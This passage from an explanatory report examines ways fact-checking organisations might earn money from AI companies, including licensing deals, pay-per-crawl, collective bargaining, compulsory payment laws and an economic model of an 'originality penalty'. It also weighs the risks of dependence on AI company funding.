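Several kinds of payment could reach fact-checkers, and an organisation could combine them:

| Option | How it works | Likely payer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | One publisher sells an AI company access to its articles | Large AI companies | Small organisations seldom get an offer |
| Payment per crawl or use | Bots pay for each page, or publishers share the income from each answer | AI companies, their subscribers or advertisers | Popular rumours earn the most |
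| Collective bargaining | Many publishers sell one licence and divide the money | AI companies | Companies can refuse to negotiate |
| Legal duty | A law sets a fee or forces companies to bargain | Platforms or AI companies | Companies may drop the material instead |
| Public or charitable funds | Funders pay for checks that stay free to use | Taxpayers, foundations, members | Governments and foundations change their priorities |
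| Tools and services | Fact-checkers sell software, monitoring or training | Businesses and newsrooms | Paid work can crowd out public checks |

### Who gets licensing deals

The largest known deals have gone to large publishers. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) lists an estimated $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, and about $20 million a year from Amazon to The New York Times. OpenAI has signed with about 35 publishers. Local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English and many specialist outlets are largely absent, and most fact-checking organisations belong to at least one of those groups.

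These figures come from a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, whose researchers interviewed or consulted more than 35 publishers, creators and licensing startups. One of its two writers, Courtney Radsch, summarises it in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Radsch argues that publishers are in a double bind. They need licensing income because AI products reduce their traffic, but some of the technology companies behind those products also run the marketplaces where publishers would earn it.

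Radsch also says that the extra traffic publishers once got from signing a deal has "essentially evaporated". The data don't quite support this. During 2025, the rate at which people clicked through from AI systems fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with deals and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. The rate for publishers with deals was therefore 11 times that of the others at first and about five times by the end. The absolute advantage shrank much more, from 80 extra visits per 1,000 opportunities to click to about 10. Some of the remaining advantage may exist because AI companies sign well-known publishers, whose links people would be more likely to click anyway.

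So a deal doesn't protect a publisher's traffic. Outsiders can't tell whether the money makes up for the lost visits, because most contracts are confidential and publishers rarely disclose how much income each lost visit cost them.

### Agreements that cover fact-checks

Snopes has two agreements with public terms. One is with ProRata, which announced in December 2024 that Snopes and many other publishers had licensed their work to its AI search engine, Gist.ai. ProRata gives publishers half of its revenue, divided according to how much each contributed to the answers. Columbia Journalism Review points out that ProRata would have to persuade the companies behind the dominant language models to adopt its system to make a real impact.

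In June 2026, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources its staff consider reliable, and named Snopes among its partners. A subscription costs $6 a month, and NewsGuard promises to split revenue equally with the publishers it cites. Richmond, Snopes's chief executive, said at the launch that the site restricts most AI chatbots from copying its work but was happy to join a model that "does this the right way".

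Neither company has said how much Snopes has earned. If 10,000 people paid NewsGuard the full price, they would bring in $60,000 a month, of which $30,000 would go to publishers. If Snopes earned 1% of the publishers' share, it would get $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, enough for about two checks at $1,600 each. Selected partners can also earn half of the revenue from subscribers they introduce. These subscribers pay about $4 a month after a one-third discount, so the partner gets about $2 a month from each. A partner would need to introduce about 67 people who stayed for a year to pay for one check.

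AFP, which employs many fact-checkers, made a larger deal with the French company Mistral AI in January 2025. Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025) announces that its chatbot, Le Chat, will draw on AFP's 2,300 daily news stories in six languages. The announcement doesn't mention fact-checks. The companies kept the terms secret, according to The Decoder's *In another sign of the great convergence, Mistral AI teams up*.

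Money that AI companies pay newsrooms may not reach fact-checkers. The Washington Post signed a contract with OpenAI in April 2025 that lets ChatGPT summarize, quote and link to its articles, according to Digiday. Three months later Glenn Kessler left, and the paper dropped its Fact Checker column. Similarly, Meta stopped paying American fact-checkers and has since signed AI licensing deals with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others, and a multimillion-dollar one with News Corp, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp* (2026).

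### Paying by the page or by the answer

Payment per crawl needs no negotiation. According to Digiday, when a bot tries to open a page, TollBit redirects it to a payment screen with a fee set by the publisher. If a fact-checker charged one cent per crawl, it would need 160,000 paid crawls to cover a check that cost $1,600. A debunking of the story about Michelle Obama might eventually reach that number, but the Manchester lease check almost certainly wouldn't, so this kind of payment would push fact-checkers towards popular rumours, much as advertising does.

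The money could also go to the wrong publisher. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) points out that whoever controls access to a page isn't always the creator or owner of its content. A news site could charge for a fact-check it republished from another organisation.

Sharing income from each answer would avoid some of these problems if anyone could measure what each source contributed. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reviews methods for doing this. A well-known one, Data Shapley, measures how much worse a model would be without a given source, across different combinations of the other sources. This often means retraining the model many times, so it is practical only for dividing money among a few large suppliers. Paying by volume takes much less computation but rewards anyone who submits large amounts of AI-written filler.

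ProRata estimates the share of each answer that came from each publisher. Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about the Manchester lease. Four use newspaper reports to give background about the prime minister, and one uses Full Fact to give the council's reply. If each sentence counts equally, Full Fact earns a fifth of the payment, even though its sentence is the only one that settles the question. ProRata's method is proprietary and may give that sentence more weight, but its importance would be hard to detect from the text alone.

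### Bargaining as a group

Danish publishers have gone furthest in negotiating together. Almost the whole industry belongs to one organisation, DPCMO, so a company that wants to license Danish news can't just pick the largest newspaper. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with several search engines, but no deal with most of the large AI companies. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay. The group announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

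The RSL Collective is trying something similar worldwide. It has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, and plans to sell AI companies access to all of their work for one price. In WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), a representative says that AI companies wouldn't need 100,000 separate contracts and that the nonprofit would pass the income on to publishers. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute spoke to RSL's co-founder.

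Fact-checkers could form a group of their own, since the International Fact-Checking Network already accredits about 182 organisations. If one AI company paid them $20 million a year, as one reportedly pays The New York Times, each would get about $110,000 if they split it equally. Over a third of the organisations surveyed had a total 2025 budget smaller than that. Nobody has offered such a sum, and the group would struggle to demand it while most members let crawlers use their sites for free.

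### Why a buyer might pay too little for original work

A group could also correct a less obvious problem, according to *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a mathematical model of a market with many creators and one AI company. The company first offers each creator a price per unit of effort. The creators then decide how much effort to put in, and the company uses their work to estimate the right answers to its users' questions. The more precise its estimates, the more it earns.

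Creator i's work is:

X + ε_i + β_i η

X is the right answer, and ε_i is creator i's own error, which shrinks with effort. Creators also share an error, η, such as a common prejudice or a fashionable mistake, and β_i is how strongly η affects creator i. β_i is near zero for an original creator but high for an imitator, so a second imitator adds little to what the company learned from the first.

If the company can use everything for free, it offers creators nothing and they do nothing. Creators still do too little even if the law requires the company to get their consent and pay them.

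Suppose each hour of an original creator's work is worth $100 to the company. Each extra hour is harder for the creator to spare, so they would work the fiftieth hour for $50 but the hundredth only for $100. Ideally, the creator would work 100 hours, since they would want more than $100 for any hour after that. But the company pays the same rate for every hour, so to get h hours it has to pay $h for each. For 100 hours it would pay $10,000, which is all the work is worth, and make no profit. Its profit is largest at 50 hours, when it pays $2,500 for work worth $5,000, so it buys half the ideal amount.

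The company buys closer to the ideal amount with imitators than with original work. One more hour costs it about 2h dollars, because it pays $h for that hour and has to raise the rate on the others. For original work, the company stops when 2h = 100, so h = 50, which is half the ideal amount. In a large market of imitators, the value of another hour falls steeply as their work accumulates, roughly as k ÷ h², where k is a constant. The ideal amount is where h = k ÷ h², so h³ = k. The company stops where 2h = k ÷ h², so h³ = k ÷ 2, and it buys 1 ÷ ∛2, or about 79%, of the ideal amount.

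Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". Original creators' effort falls further below what would be best for everyone than imitators' effort does, though original creators don't necessarily get a lower rate.

Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that negotiates for all the creators and combines an hourly rate with a fixed payment. In the example, it would set the rate at $100 an hour, so that the creator works all 100 hours, then return a fixed $2,500 to the company. The company therefore pays $7,500 for work worth $10,000 and keeps $2,500, the same as before. The creator, whose effort costs $5,000, also keeps $2,500, twice as much as before. This split assumes equal bargaining power and no running costs. The organisation would also need to know how original everyone's work is, and the researchers warn that their proposal isn't a definitive policy.

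If the company can't tell original work from imitation, original creators may leave over time, much as careful fact-checkers do in Cao's model. When additional imitations add almost no value and one creator in ten is original, the company can't afford to pay each creator more than about a tenth of what an original creator's work is worth. Accreditation wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't show which of an organisation's checks contain something new.

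### What this means for a rare local fact-check

The Manchester check was highly original because no one else had published the council's reply. The model implies that an AI company would pay for too little work of this kind.

The problem may be worse in practice than in the model. In the model, all creators help to answer the same questions, so an original creator improves many of the company's answers. The council's reply improves only answers about one lease. If 500 people ask about the lease and each better answer earns the company one cent, the check is worth $5 to the company but costs $1,600 to produce. Even a fair price would fall far short of that cost. The check may be worth far more to the public, because it can stop a false accusation from spreading among people who never ask a chatbot about it, but the company earns nothing from that.

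The model is too pessimistic in other ways. It predicts that fact-checkers will make no effort if AI companies pay nothing, yet they have published tens of thousands of checks a year without that money because other people pay them. It also includes only one buyer, whereas several AI companies competing for the same work might bid up the price.

Public and charitable money suits local fact-checks better than licensing does, because a funder can pay for a benefit that nobody can sell. Readers can also fund this work. Richmond has asked for 30,000 paying members so that Snopes can start hiring again, and most of the work they fund stays free to everyone else. A bargaining group could also reserve part of its income for languages and regions with few fact-checkers. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* makes a similar proposal, calling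 for payment systems that must include smaller, regional and non-English publishers.

### The case against compulsory payment

Because voluntary deals leave out most publishers, Radsch wants laws that set rates for everyone or make AI companies bargain with publishers as a group. Publishers in Germany and Indonesia have called for similar measures, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news*.

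The most basic objection is that nobody owns a fact, and copyright protects only the wording of a fact-check. Courts haven't even settled whether AI companies may copy protected wording for training. Dai and colleagues describe two American rulings from 2025 about AI companies that had trained on pirated books. One judge ruled against Anthropic over the pirated copies but allowed training on books it had bought. The other ruled for Meta on similar facts, but said better evidence might have changed the result.

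A law that made people pay for facts would go much further than copyright does, and it could hurt fact-checkers, who constantly reuse what newspapers, scientists and other fact-checkers have found. If a chatbot owed Full Fact money for repeating the council's reply, a newspaper could argue that Full Fact owed it money for repeating a quotation. Lawmakers could limit the duty to large AI companies, but payment would then depend on who used a fact rather than on the fact itself.

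The law might also hurt small AI developers if it replaces free use, because Google can bear any fee more easily than a startup can. But a fixed fee could help startups if it replaces private deals. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that exclusive access to good data can entrench a dominant company. In ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, Kristelia García recommends compulsory licences for that reason, since they would give small developers access that only the largest can afford now.

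Companies can also respond to a payment law by dropping the material. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada after a 2023 law required platforms to pay for it, and briefly did the same in Australia in 2021. Google threatened to remove links to Californian news sites in 2023. An AI company that excluded fact-checks to avoid a fee would give its users worse answers, just as if the fact-checkers had blocked it. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), which recounts this history, gives one reason to expect a different outcome with AI. Meta could say its users didn't come for news, but AI companies need reliable text and have already taken a great deal of it.

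Even if the companies paid, fact-checkers could end up as dependent on them as they were on Meta. In 2020 and 2021, Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for news over three years. Facebook began to withdraw in 2022, and Google made large cuts to its news division in 2023. If the made-up organisation replaced its $200,000 from Meta with $200,000 from one AI company, it would still lose half its income when the contract ended. If four companies paid $50,000 each, losing one would cost it an eighth of its income.

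Four contracts are safer than one only if they don't all end together, and in 2025 several sponsors cut back within months of one another. A fact-checker would also have to judge claims about the companies that paid it, including claims about how accurate their chatbots are. Disclosure under the International Fact-Checking Network's rules would usually make readers aware of this conflict of interest but would not remove it.
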